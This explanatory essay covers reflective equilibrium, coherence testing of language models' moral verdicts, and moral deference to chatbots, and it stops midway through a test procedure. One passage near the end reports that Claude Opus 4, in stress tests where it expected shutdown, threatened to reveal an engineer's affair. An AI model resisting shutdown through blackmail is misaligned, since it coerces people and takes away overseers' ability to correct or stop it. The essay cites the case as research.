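# Checking AI moral judgments against principles and cases, and when to defer to them

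## Moral judgments by machines: the terms and the two questions

A large language model is a program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. People ask these chatbots moral questions and get answers. In one everyday dilemma, someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds a buyer online who will pay $300, and must decide whether to keep the promise. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, took this dilemma from a psychological scale of everyday moral conflicts and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write four sentences of advice for each side. The reason given for honouring the deal was that trust and integrity matter more than money. The reasons for taking the $300 were that the market offers a fair opportunity, the extra $100 could go towards education or better equipment, and the uncle will likely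 understand.

Both passages read smoothly, but the seller can act on only one. Whichever one the chatbot gives, the seller has to decide whether the answer is good and whether to accept it because the chatbot gave it.

Whether a moral judgment is correct is a different question from whether to rely on its source. A friend with terrible judgment can reach the right answer by luck, but his say-so is still no reason to believe it. Similarly, it may have been sensible to listen to a wise adviser even if she turns out to be wrong in a particular case. The two questions are still related, because a source whose answers keep failing tests deserves less trust.

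### How a language model arrives at a moral verdict

A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given a stretch of text. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions come close to what people wrote. They don't have to write in any moral rules at this stage. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, thinks that models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding this way, which puzzles him because the same text contains so much bad moral reasoning.

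In post-training, the next stage, developers have people or other models grade sample answers, then adjust the model to make the kinds of answer that were graded well more probable. The graders can use written principles as their standard. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes one such round. Anthropic wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer or its reasons towards what the user appears to want, in relationship advice. Its researchers built artificial scenarios based on the ways real users push back and had Claude produce two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the responses followed the company's "constitution", the document that describes how Claude should behave. A verdict about the laptop therefore reflects both a vast number of human opinions and a company's decisions about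 what a good answer looks like.

When the seller types in the question, the model builds its reply one token at a time, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it has just computed. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. At a high temperature, unlikely tokens come up more often, and at zero the model should in theory always take the most probable one. If the probabilities lean only slightly towards keeping the promise, a second reply can start to favour breaking it, and the sentences that follow will then support that verdict. Setting the temperature to zero does not quite remove the problem. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the commercial services through which researchers reach these models are not fully deterministic even then.

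Verdicts also vary because the probabilities depend on everything in the prompt, including the wording, the order of the sentences and any instructions a company has placed before the conversation. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) found that models changed their verdicts far more often when the same conflict was told from another person's point of view than when only the surface wording changed.

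All this makes it a little unclear what "the model's answer" refers to. Lazar imagines a model whose individual replies vary but which, over many tries, gives one clear overall result. He asks whether the variance makes the model morally incompetent or whether the overall result is its true answer. Researchers can ask a hundred times to find that result, but the seller with the laptop will probably ask once and see only a single reply.

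It is also unclear how much of this is reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that draws on work by Julia Haas and colleagues, describes a "facsimile problem", which is that it is hard to tell from the outside whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training text. It also notes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and need not have a stable one of its own. It is therefore safest to use "moral judgment", when speaking of a model, to mean its verdict on what is right, wrong or permissible, and to leave open whether the model believes anything. Similarly, in *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar apply moral words to models without claiming that a model has moral status or can bear guilt. Where a model fails, they place any guilt or blame with its user or developer.

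### Judgments, principles and three kinds of stability

"You should keep your promise to your uncle" is a judgment about a case. "People should keep their promises unless doing so causes serious harm" is a principle, a general moral statement that covers more than one case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* refines this distinction by defining judgments as the views a person actually holds, however general, and principles as candidate statements of the outlook behind those views.

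Some moral judgments deserve more weight than others. The American philosopher John Rawls wanted moral inquiry to start from considered judgments, which people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly. They know the relevant facts, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the result. The seller fails the last condition because he has $100 at stake. The equivalent for a model is harder to specify, since it has no use for the money but may well be biased towards a user who does. In Rawls's method, reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts judgments and principles to each other, in the light of relevant arguments and theories, until they agree.

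Lazar supplies some more terms that are useful for testing models. Consistency means giving the same answer to the same question. A chatbot is inconsistent if it advises the seller to keep the promise, then advises selling online when the seller pastes the identical question into a new chat.

Robustness means giving the same answer when only morally irrelevant features of the question change. Suppose the seller mentions the promise first and the online offer second, and the chatbot recommends keeping the promise. When the seller swaps the two sentences, it recommends taking the $300. Tennant and colleagues compare this to a calculator that returns 4 for 3+1 and 5 for 1+3. The inconsistency is enough to show that something has gone wrong, even without inspecting the working.

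A robust adviser should still change its verdict when a morally relevant fact changes. In an example from the same paper, a person ought to keep a promise to meet a friend for coffee, until they learn on the way that their child has had a medical emergency. Whoever designs a robustness test must therefore first decide which features are irrelevant, and that is partly a moral decision. The order of two sentences is easy to classify as irrelevant, but a change of narrator is harder to classify because it can alter what a reader infers about the people involved.

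Coherence requires answers to make sense together when the questions differ in some relevant way. The chatbot would be incoherent if it approved of breaking the promise to the uncle for an extra $100 but condemned breaking the same promise, with nothing else changed, for an extra $1,000. Either answer might pass on its own, so a test that scores one case at a time will miss the problem. Sets of three or more answers can also be incoherent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test in which models choose the morally worse of two wrongs, with each pair presented in both orders. If a model chooses lying as worse than theft, theft as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than lying, no ranking of the three fits its choices.

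Lazar treats an apparent conflict as a reason to revise something, possibly the older judgment, so coherence does not require always sticking to past answers. Authors also use terms differently. Snoswell and colleagues, for example, count as studies of "consistency" both those that compare a model's answers across similar scenarios and those that repeat one question. A model could pass all of these tests while giving awful advice, such as recommending that people cheat their relatives on every occasion, however the question is worded.

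### Taking facts, being persuaded, and deferring

*Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell, 2012), published a decade before ChatGPT, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. It seemed fine to Howell to rely on the map but not on the moral app, and he wanted to know why. *Moral Testimony* (Fletcher, 2016) draws the same contrast with the example of a friend. You are on your way to a boxing match, and she tells you that the stadium is on 21st Street, so you head there. She then tells you that it is wrong to watch boxing, so you go back to your hotel. Going back to the hotel because of what she said looks odd in a way that heading to 21st Street does not.

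A source can change someone's moral view in different ways, and separating them helps locate the oddness. One way is by supplying facts. A person who is unsure about capital punishment can ask an expert whether it deters crime and how many prisoners courts later exonerate. The expert provides the facts, but the person still makes the moral judgment. A seller who asks a chatbot what similar laptops sell for online is doing much the same.

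Persuasion works through reasons. Landes and colleagues describe a buyer who wants an expensive mountain bike until a friend reminds him that he only plans to ride five flat, paved miles to work. He sees the point and changes his mind. The friend need not be an authority on bikes, or even honest, because the buyer can judge the reason for himself. Likewise, a chatbot might mention that the uncle has probably stopped looking for another laptop. If the seller sees why that matters, the chatbot's reliability is no longer relevant.

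Howell defines deference as forming and sustaining a belief on the basis of someone's believing it. The word "sustaining" is important because a person who forms a belief on advice may later see the reasons for it and no longer need the advice, whereas a belief held by deference still depends on the source. A rough check is to ask whether the belief would lose its support if the source turned out to be worthless, as it would if it rested on deference rather than on reasons the person had grasped. Since it is doubtful that a chatbot believes anything, Howell's definition needs a small change for machines. Moral deference is accepting a moral judgment because a source gave it, and not because one sees the reasons for it.

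Such deference is pure when the person deferring already knows every relevant non-moral fact that the source knows. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, whom Fletcher quotes, describes it as treating the other person as having "purely moral information that one lacks". In one of Fletcher's cases, you and a friend share all the relevant facts about the death penalty. You have thought it over and either find it permissible or cannot decide. You then conclude that it is wrong solely because your friend says so.

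Pure cases are rarer than they seem. Suppose you already think that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain. An expert on animal pain, who you know shares that view, tells you only that eating fish is wrong. You can infer that fish feel pain and draw the moral conclusion yourself. If a chatbot says only "don't do it", you could infer a fact in the same way, perhaps about the law.

Howell further distinguishes two kinds of deference. A believer may ask a priest how to weigh values they share, using the priest as a sort of "moral calculator", or may adopt a wholly new value on the priest's word. Howell finds the second more troubling. He also distinguishes deferring in belief from deferring in action. A man can wear the shirt his wife picks without forming a view on whether it looks best, and the seller could likewise follow the chatbot's advice without forming a view on whether it is right.

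In practice the categories mix, because chatbots usually give reasons along with a verdict. The seller may be persuaded partly by the argument and partly by the thought that the machine tends to be right. Landes and colleagues count this as partial deference, but note that some philosophers reserve "deference" for cases in which the source's judgment overrides all other considerations.

### Why the questions have become pressing

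Artificial moral advisors, AI systems that give people moral advice, used to be only a proposal in philosophy. General-purpose chatbots now give such advice, though nobody designed them for it. Anthropic analysed a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that about 6% were requests for personal guidance, with ethics as one of nine topics. That figure is a poor measure of moral advice because most of these conversations concerned health, careers, relationships or money, and the count excluded general questions of opinion, such as whether eating meat is wrong. Among the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did.

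*Who's in Charge?* (2026) documents real conversations, some of them more than 200 exchanges long, in which people sought an AI's permission for choices about spending, dating and work. They often adopted its standards without doing their own moral reasoning. A popular model can also mislead far more people than a friend with strange views about promises could, because it advises millions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) warns that even small systematic differences in AI advice could shift behaviour across a population, such as how generously people donate.

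AI agents raise the stakes in a different way because they act in a user's place. Lazar argues that capable agents will face too many kinds of situation for any list of rules to cover, and that having a person review every choice would lose the benefits people build agents for. A seller who hands the whole laptop sale to an agent has in effect accepted its moral judgments in advance, and may never learn that there was a moral choice to make.

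### Where the views divide

One way to test a model's moral answers is to check their coherence, meaning how well they fit with one another, with principles and with considered judgments about cases. A rival approach scores the answers against those of the general public or of experts. Others want answers to be reasonable, meaning well argued and within the range that reasonable people could accept. These tests can be combined, and Lazar wants both reasonableness and coherence.

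The dispute about moral deference is older than chatbots. In the talk *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, McGrath (2026) extends it to artificial moral advisors and asks why something seems amiss with a person who outsources moral judgments if moral knowledge can come from any source that yields other knowledge. Defenders of deference hold that a person may accept a moral verdict simply because a machine gave it, when the machine judges such matters more reliably than the person does. Critics hold that something valuable is lost when people settle moral questions this way, even if the source is reliable and the answer correct. On the middle view, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) formulates as "Total Evidence AI Deference", users weigh the machine's output alongside their own reasons. This view rejects preemption, the policy of letting the output replace those reasons.

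## How wide reflective equilibrium works

The method began in logic. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a good rule of reasoning agrees with the particular inferences people accept, and that people should in turn correct inferences that clash with rules they refuse to give up. For example, many gamblers feel that red is due after a long run of black. They should give up that feeling because it conflicts with rules about chance that account for many other inferences they accept. In his earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Norman Daniels stresses that Goodman wanted the method to correct how people reason, not just catalogue it.

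Rawls brought the idea into ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or social position. If the rules they would pick clash with our considered judgments about justice, we may need to change either our description of the choice or the judgments. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, points out that Rawls first defined "reflective equilibrium" for this purpose, as the state we reach once we have resolved those clashes.

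The term has since spread well beyond that use. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, lists three meanings: a state of someone's beliefs, a method of doing philosophy, and a theory of what justifies beliefs. A person can find the method useful without accepting the theory.

### Collecting, filtering and revising judgments

The method starts with the moral judgments a person already holds, from verdicts on particular cases to general principles. Someone working out her view of promises might write down that a seller should honour a deal with his uncle, that a friend's failure to meet her was wrong because it hurt her, and that people ought to keep their word.

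She then sets aside the judgments she has reason to distrust. Rawls's conditions (knowing the facts, being calm, having no stake in the answer) remove some of them. The *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* handout also removes judgments made with hesitation and those that change over time.

Philosophers have found a problem with nearly every one of these filters. People may recognize terrible wrongs better when they are outraged than when they are calm. Throwing out judgments in which a person has a stake seems unfair to ethical egoism, the theory that people ought to do what benefits themselves. The confidence filter can also remove judgments that might have led someone to better views. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with firm far-right commitments also feels some pull towards equality and liberty but is unsure about both. The filter would discard those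 hesitant judgments before he starts.

The handout's suggested fix is to treat the filters as beliefs, open to revision like any others. This fits the spirit of the method better than a fixed list, though it makes even the choice of starting material provisional.

Next, she looks for principles that account for the remaining judgments. Rawls's standard is that someone who knew the circumstances and applied the principles conscientiously and intelligently would reach the same judgments for the same reasons. "Keep your promises unless keeping them causes serious harm" accounts well for the judgments that the seller should honour the deal and that a parent may miss a coffee date when a child has a medical emergency.

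Eventually a principle and a judgment will conflict, and she will have to change one of them. Daniels gives an example of changing the judgment. Many people start out thinking that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race, since both traits seem morally irrelevant. But because everyone ages, a rule that treats the old differently from the young treats each person the same way if it is applied over whole lifetimes. A racial rule never does, because nobody changes race. People who notice this difference may decide that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable.

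Rawls says only that a person can choose which side of a conflict to change. She could choose arbitrarily, which would make the result worthless. She could make whichever change seems more plausible to her, or whichever change really is more plausible, whether or not she can tell. The usual reading is that she goes by what seems plausible on reflection. But if only the conflicts she notices count, a lazy or illogical person reaches equilibrium very quickly. The handout concludes that at least some facts outside her mind, such as whether two of her beliefs really are inconsistent, must bear on what she should revise.

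She repeats the process until nothing more needs changing. She may revise any belief, including the ones she started with, and Rawls does not promise that the process will finish.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Rawls hinted in 1971 that this process comes in two versions, and he named them in a 1974 lecture, *The Independence of Moral Theory*. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person considers only principles that more or less match what she already thinks and resolves minor discrepancies, so the result describes her existing outlook. Rawls compared this to the work of a linguist who finds the grammar behind a speaker's sense of which sentences are correct. The linguist doesn't need to ask whether the speaker ought to have a different grammar. In ethics, though, people most want to know whether someone ought to have a different outlook, because a utilitarian (who thinks the right act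 is the one that produces the most wellbeing) and a libertarian can each make their own views consistent and still disagree about nearly everything.

Wide reflective equilibrium tests the person's views much more severely. She has to consider rival principles and the arguments for them, including principles that do not match her judgments at all. One rival is the utilitarian principle that people should break a promise whenever doing so produces more good overall. Under this principle, the seller should take the $300 if the extra $100 does more good than the uncle's disappointment does harm. She may reject the principle because of that conclusion, or she may find the arguments for it so strong that she changes her mind about the uncle.

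She also brings in background theories about people, society and morality. Suppose she thinks the point of promising is to let people plan around what others will do. That theory counts against the utilitarian rival, because nobody can plan around a promise that lapses whenever breaking it would have slightly better results. Psychology and economics matter too, since a principle that people could never live by is a poor candidate. A device such as Rawls's veil of ignorance may also give her a new argument for a principle, but only if she finds the device itself convincing.

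Philosophers disagree about how much protection the original judgments should have from revision. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, because a set of beliefs can be coherent merely by leaving out whatever conflicts with it, and the original judgments tie the set to something outside itself. Michael DePaul gives them no special standing. On his view, a person may read Marx or Nietzsche, undergo something like a conversion, and keep hardly any of her original moral beliefs. Rawls also allowed for radical shifts, though he treated some convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, as provisional fixed points.

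The standard account of the wide version comes from Daniels's 1979 article *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics*. He describes it as coherence among three sets of beliefs held by one person: considered moral judgments, moral principles and background theories. This is probably not quite what Rawls meant. In the 1974 lecture, Rawls argued that moral theory is largely independent of the theory of meaning and of questions about personal identity, but Daniels draws some of his background theories from these fields. Mikhail also reads Daniels's account as deliberately non-psychological and Rawls's as partly psychological.

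### Why background theories need their own support

Adding a third set of beliefs helps only if it brings in something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which it doesn't. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts the principle that society should make sure nobody is. To support the principle further, he adds two theories. One is that nobody should be badly off except through their own genuine choices. The other is that nobody makes genuine choices, because everything people do is determined. Together they imply that nobody should be badly off at all, which supports his principle.

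If his only reason for believing that nobody makes genuine choices is his conviction that nobody should be very badly off, his argument is circular. Without that conviction, he has no reason to believe the claim about choice. Without that claim, the rest of his theory allows people to be very badly off if they chose badly, so it doesn't support his principle either. His beliefs fit together, but the fit gives him no new reason to accept them.

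Daniels's independence constraint blocks this move by requiring that the judgments supporting the background theories differ, to some significant extent, from those supporting the principles. The man could meet this constraint by basing his view of choice on physics or neuroscience. That view could then have turned out differently whatever he thought about poverty, so its agreement with his principle would give the principle some support.

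Daniels compares the constraint to the way scientists separate laws from accidental generalisations. Every coin in someone's pocket today may be silver, but no theory explains why, so there is no reason to expect the same of tomorrow's coins. A principle that fits all of a person's judgments might also fit them by accident. DePaul thinks that checking enough cases would expose such accidents without any special constraint, and that anyone who invented background theories to suit her moral judgments would not be following the method anyway. But people can reason in a circle without meaning to, and more cases won't help much if one bias has shaped the judgments about all of them. Margaret Holmgren suggests using both the constraint and a large number of cases, which seems right.

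In a finished equilibrium, the principles are supposed to account for all of a person's considered judgments, so in a sense every judgment constrains them. This makes it hard, according to the handout, to say what it would mean for a judgment to support the theories but not the principles. The constraint is clear enough in flagrant cases like the one above, but much less clear in a large web of beliefs.

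### A formal model

Terms such as "fit" and "adjust" are vague, and critics have wondered whether they describe a definite method. In response, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a version that a computer can run in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*.

Their model starts with a fixed pool of sentences on some topic, along with the negation of each, and a fixed list of which sentences imply which others. A person's position has two parts. Her commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences, the principles, together with everything they imply. The model scores each position on three qualities:

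- Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and a penalty of 0.3 for each sentence the theory implies on which the person has no view.
- Systematicity rewards theories that get a lot out of a few principles. The penalty is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content, so a theory with a single principle has no penalty.
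- Faithfulness measures how much of the starting point survives. Each initial commitment that the person has since denied or dropped costs 1, and new commitments cost nothing.

For account and faithfulness, the total penalty is divided by the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one. Each of the three results, x, then goes into the same function, G(x) = 1 − x², where a perfect score is 1. Because x is squared, small departures from perfection lower the score very little, but large ones lower it a lot.

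The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues use

score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

The person improves her position in alternating steps. She holds her commitments fixed and switches to the theory that gives the highest score. Then she holds the theory fixed and switches to the commitments that give the highest score, breaking ties at random. She stops when neither step changes anything. The paper proves that the score never falls and that the process always ends.

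One of its examples has seven sentences. Sentences 1 and 2 are rival principles, since 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. The person starts out accepting sentences 3 to 7, which are consistent, but neither principle can explain all of them. Her first choice of principles is a tie. In the run the paper describes, she adopts 2 and 3, then rejects 4 to bring her commitments into line with them.

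She then drops 3 as a principle. This raises systematicity by 1/49 and lowers account by 1/49, so the change is an improvement only because systematicity has a weight of 0.55 and account has 0.35. She is still committed to 3, but her theory does not explain it. Dropping that commitment too raises account by 1/49 and lowers faithfulness by 3/49. After weighting, the gain is about 0.0071 and the loss about 0.0061, so she gives up a judgment she held from the beginning for an improvement of about 0.001. She would have kept it if the weight on faithfulness had been more than a third of the weight on account.

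Beisbart and colleagues also ran 500 simulations from random starting commitments. The process reached the best available score in 95% of them, and 75% of those runs ended in full equilibria, in which the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else. In another 500 runs they kept their four example cases and varied the weights at random, and the figures were 88% and 65%. The process can miss the best position because each step changes either the theory or the commitments, and sometimes both would have to change at once.

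These results show that the core of the method is consistent and can resolve contradictions. They don't show much about how well it would work for a person with thousands of moral beliefs, since the simulations use only seven sentences. The model also treats all commitments as equally firm. It covers only narrow equilibrium, although Beisbart and colleagues suggest that background theories could be added as a further set of fixed sentences that the person must not contradict.

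### A simplified example: when to give up a judgment

A smaller example, with simplified scoring, makes the role of the weights easier to see. Suppose someone has six judgments about promises. Five fit principle P, "keep your promises unless keeping them causes serious harm". The sixth is that it is fine to break a promise to a large company that will never notice. She can adopt P and revise the sixth judgment, or she can keep all six by adopting Q, a set of principles with exceptions for large companies and unnoticed breaches.

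Her theory ends up matching her judgments either way, so account is 1 for both P and Q. Let systematicity be 1 for P and 0.5 for Q, which is more cluttered. Faithfulness in this example is the share of her original judgments that she keeps.

| Option | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, sixth judgment revised | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
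| Q, all six judgments kept | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

She should change her mind about the company under the first set of weights, but keep her judgment and accept the messier theory under the second. Her judgments, the principles and the facts are the same in both columns. P scores half a point higher than Q on systematicity and a sixth of a point lower on faithfulness, so Q wins only when faithfulness has more than three times the weight of systematicity.

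The result also depends on the shape of the scoring function. The actual model uses a squared penalty, so revising one judgment in six adds a penalty of only 1/36, and P scores higher than Q with both sets of weights (0.98 to 0.95 with the second). Q would score higher only if faithfulness weighed more than eighteen times as much as systematicity. Each further revision adds a larger penalty, 3/36 for the second and 5/36 for the third.

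She could also cheat by writing Q's exceptions into one very long sentence and calling it a single principle, which would count as perfectly systematic in the model. Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping such sentences out of the pool. Someone then has to decide which sentences are too complicated to be principles, and that decision, like the weights, can determine the outcome.

Beisbart and colleagues describe several ways to settle what the weights should be, but don't choose among them. Perhaps one narrow range of weights is part of what reflective equilibrium means, or perhaps the right weights depend on the topic. The choice might also belong to the person using the method, in which case the method gives her little guidance. Anyone who claims that a person or a language model should revise a judgment for the sake of coherence is therefore assuming an answer, usually without saying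 so.

### Does it only tidy up prejudice?

Several of the method's best-known critics object to its reliance on the moral beliefs we start with. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief gives us no reason to think the belief credible. If the initial beliefs aren't credible, making them agree with each other may produce only a consistent fiction. R. M. Hare similarly worried that these beliefs could be prejudices, and thought Rawls had rigged his imaginary contract to give the results he already wanted.

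Peter Singer also explains where the bad judgments come from. Most people think it is wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that will kill five others, yet they accept diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. Brain-imaging work has linked the footbridge case with more activity in areas that process emotion. Singer attributes this to our ancestors having lived for a very long time with the danger of being killed at close range, but never with the danger of someone diverting a trolley. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether someone kills at close range or by diverting a trolley, so he sees no reason for a theory to respect the judgments that depend on it.

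The objection succeeds against narrow equilibrium. Suppose a person's initial commitments are exactly what a single vicious principle implies. In the formal model, she scores 1 on all three measures because her theory matches her commitments, she has only one principle, and she has given up none of her initial commitments. This is the highest possible score under any weights, so the method gives her no reason to change.

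Defenders reply that wide equilibrium was designed to deal with this. Singer's story about evolution is a background theory, so anyone who finds it convincing can use the method to stop trusting her reaction to the footbridge. Singer thinks this reply makes the method "close to vacuous", because it can accommodate any criticism. T. M. Scanlon concedes much of the point but denies that the method is empty, because it doesn't allow anyone to declare a class of moral beliefs justified in advance or to exclude a class of considered judgments from the discussion. It therefore rules out methods that Brandt and Hare each proposed.

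Scanlon is right about that, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about prejudice. The wide method can correct a person's bad judgments only if she has other beliefs that conflict with them and notices the conflict. Someone committed to the view that random killing is required could pass Rawls's filters and never give up the view. Defenders compare such a person to a scientist who follows every procedure but won't give up creationism. The comparison is fair, though science has the advantage that experiments can show everyone else that the creationist is wrong.

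Knowing about a bias may not be enough to remove it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and framing of moral cases swayed professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Defenders of reflective equilibrium suggest that someone who knows about these effects can compensate for them. She probably can if she changes her procedure, for instance by working through the cases in both orders, but not just by thinking harder.

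### What if there is more than one equilibrium?

Two people can follow the method carefully and end up with conflicting principles. The same person can also reach different principles by starting on a different day or considering the arguments in a different order. Rawls accepted this possibility from the beginning. It happens even in the seven-sentence example, where the principle she has just adopted and its rival lead to equally good endings, and the choice between them is random.

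In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a model to test whether discussion would bring a community's members together. Every individual in the model was certain to reach an equilibrium, but the group rarely settled on a small number of shared equilibria, even with many constraints on how the individuals deliberated.

Critics conclude that the method can't justify anything objectively, since it would have to justify both sides of a contradiction. Scanlon answers that we don't have to accept another person's conclusions just because she reached them conscientiously. We can look for where our reasoning diverged. Perhaps we began with different judgments, or she considered a principle that we overlooked. At each point of difference we can ask who chose better, and sometimes we will find that we should change our own view. If both lines of reasoning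 still look equally good, he thinks we should say that both views are equally justified, which is itself a claim we can make objectively.

This defence is reasonable, but it gives up something many people want from a moral method. If two incompatible views can both be justified, at most one of them is true, and being in equilibrium doesn't show which. Rawls was content with this, and in the 1974 lecture he described the enterprise as "a kind of psychology" that need not assume objective moral truths. Daniels was more hopeful and tentatively suggested that agreement among different people's wide equilibria could be evidence of moral truth. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's result is a reason to expect less of this agreement than Daniels might have hoped, though their model may leave out much of the history and human nature that real people share.

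### Can anyone finish?

Taken literally, the wide method requires a person to consider every principle her judgments might plausibly fit and every relevant argument for each. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this. Daniels's version requires even more. As the handout points out, if a theory of personal identity bears on ethics, so does whatever bears on that theory, and so on until most of philosophy is involved.

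The formal model has the same problem on a small scale. A person can accept each sentence, reject it or have no view, so seven sentences allow 2,187 possible sets of commitments, and fifty allow about 7 × 10²³. At every other step, she is supposed to pick the best set. Beisbart and colleagues propose easier rules, such as changing at most one commitment at a time, but leave testing how well they perform to future work.

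The usual reply is that an ideal can be useful even if nobody reaches it. Rawls compared his principles with only a few familiar rivals, mainly utilitarianism, and claimed merely to have moved closer to the ideal. Daniels agrees that testing against some leading alternatives has to be enough, because otherwise nobody would reach a conclusion.

That is surely how anyone must proceed in practice. But the result depends on which alternatives are on the list, and there is no neutral way to draw one up. A person who compares her view of promises only with crude utilitarianism will probably keep it, but she might give it up if she also considered a more careful utilitarian theory that gives weight to people's need to plan. A claim to have reached wide equilibrium is therefore hard to assess without a list of the rivals considered and the reasons for rejecting them.

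## The view that a machine's moral answers should be tested for coherence

On the coherence view, the best way to test a chatbot's moral answers is to ask it thousands of questions and compare the replies. The tester looks for verdicts that conflict with each other, or with the principles the model gives for them, and treats each conflict as a fault until someone explains it. A person who seeks reflective equilibrium can look for conflicts among her own beliefs directly, but a tester can't do this with a chatbot.

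### What comparing answers can reveal

The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require an agreed list of right answers. Thoughtful people disagree about whether the seller may break his promise and take the $300 for his laptop, so a tester who marks "keep the promise" as correct is grading the model by her own moral views. Conflicts between answers are easier to agree on. If a chatbot tells the seller that he may back out, but tells the uncle that his nephew may not, a tester can conclude that at least one answer needs to change without knowing which.

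*VAL-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for the consistency of models' beliefs, is motivated by a similar concern about how much human values vary. It treats consistency as necessary for a model to have the right values, though a consistent model may still have the wrong ones. It also argues that when a model's answers shift with the framing of a question, its users' beliefs come to depend on framing when they should depend on evidence.

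The same idea works for judgments of degree. Lazar's research group, MINT, builds "ladders" of options that differ in only one respect. One ladder starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes, then slight pleasantness, then stronger good feelings. The model chooses between each rung and a fixed alternative. It should choose the rung more often as the feeling improves, and testing this doesn't require anyone to decide how much ten minutes of contentment is worth. If the model's preference for the rung falls as the feeling improves, its choices can form a cycle, in which it prefers slight pleasantness to a flicker of contentment, the flicker to the fixed alternative, and the fixed alternative to slight pleasantness.

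Comparing answers also exposes justifications that a model has made up for a single case. GPT-4o readily wrote reasons for both sides of the laptop dilemma, and Lazar thinks current models can easily do this for any side of a problem. Applying a reason to another case tests whether the model uses it consistently. One of GPT-4o's reasons for taking the $300 was that the market offers a fair opportunity. That reason should equally allow the uncle to back out if he finds a cheaper laptop. If the model judges it wrong for him to do so, either the cases differ in a way it hasn't mentioned, or its first answer didn't depend on the market.

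Lazar concludes that when a model's reasons have to hold up across cases, people can be more confident that those reasons track and predict what drives its judgments. This is right about prediction, but it is less clear that coherent reasons reveal what produced a verdict, since a model could apply the same rationalisation in every case. Still, being able to predict a model's answers is very useful to a person deciding whether to rely on it.

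Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency* that many failures of language models, such as adapting too closely to individual users, are difficult or impossible to detect by looking at one reply at a time. This fits with the finding in *SaGE* (2024) that accuracy and consistency were not directly related in the models of the time.

Lazar's most important argument is that if a model's moral judgments are coherent, people can use its answers in familiar cases to infer something about how it will behave in unfamiliar ones. Developers can train a model on only some of the situations it will meet, and machine-learning systems are known to be unreliable outside the range of their training. Without coherence, nobody can know how a model's beliefs and dispositions in a new setting will relate to those it showed before. Lazar wants coherence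 in conduct as well as judgment, because a model can make correct moral judgments and still not be disposed to act on them.

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, the philosopher Brophy (2025) describes a case of this kind. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, Anthropic led Claude Opus 4 to expect that it would soon be shut down. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to prevent the shutdown. Anthropic did not expect this behaviour under ordinary conditions. Testers could have asked the model any number of everyday questions about blackmail without finding the problem.

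Lazar's argument gives people a much stronger reason to distrust an incoherent model than to trust a coherent one, because the coherence may not extend beyond the training data. His own group's results hint at this limit, since the models were more coherent about statements close to their alignment training than about statements further away. Lazar suspects that the character developers train into a model may not generalize very far, but he has not yet tested this. A test set therefore needs some very strange cases, not just many variations on a familiar one about borrowed money.

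Coherence may seem an unfair standard for machines, since people are often incoherent. Lazar replies that when people are incoherent, other things help constrain their behaviour, including institutions that hold them to account, the reactions of those around them and a psychology suited to living with others. Developers might be able to build substitutes for some of these. Until they do, more depends on the coherence of the model's own judgments.

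### The test as a procedure

A full test of coherence could run as follows:

1. Ask for a verdict on a case many times, each time in a new conversation, and record how often each answer comes up.
2. Ask for the principle behind the usual verdict, in a form general enough to cover other cases.
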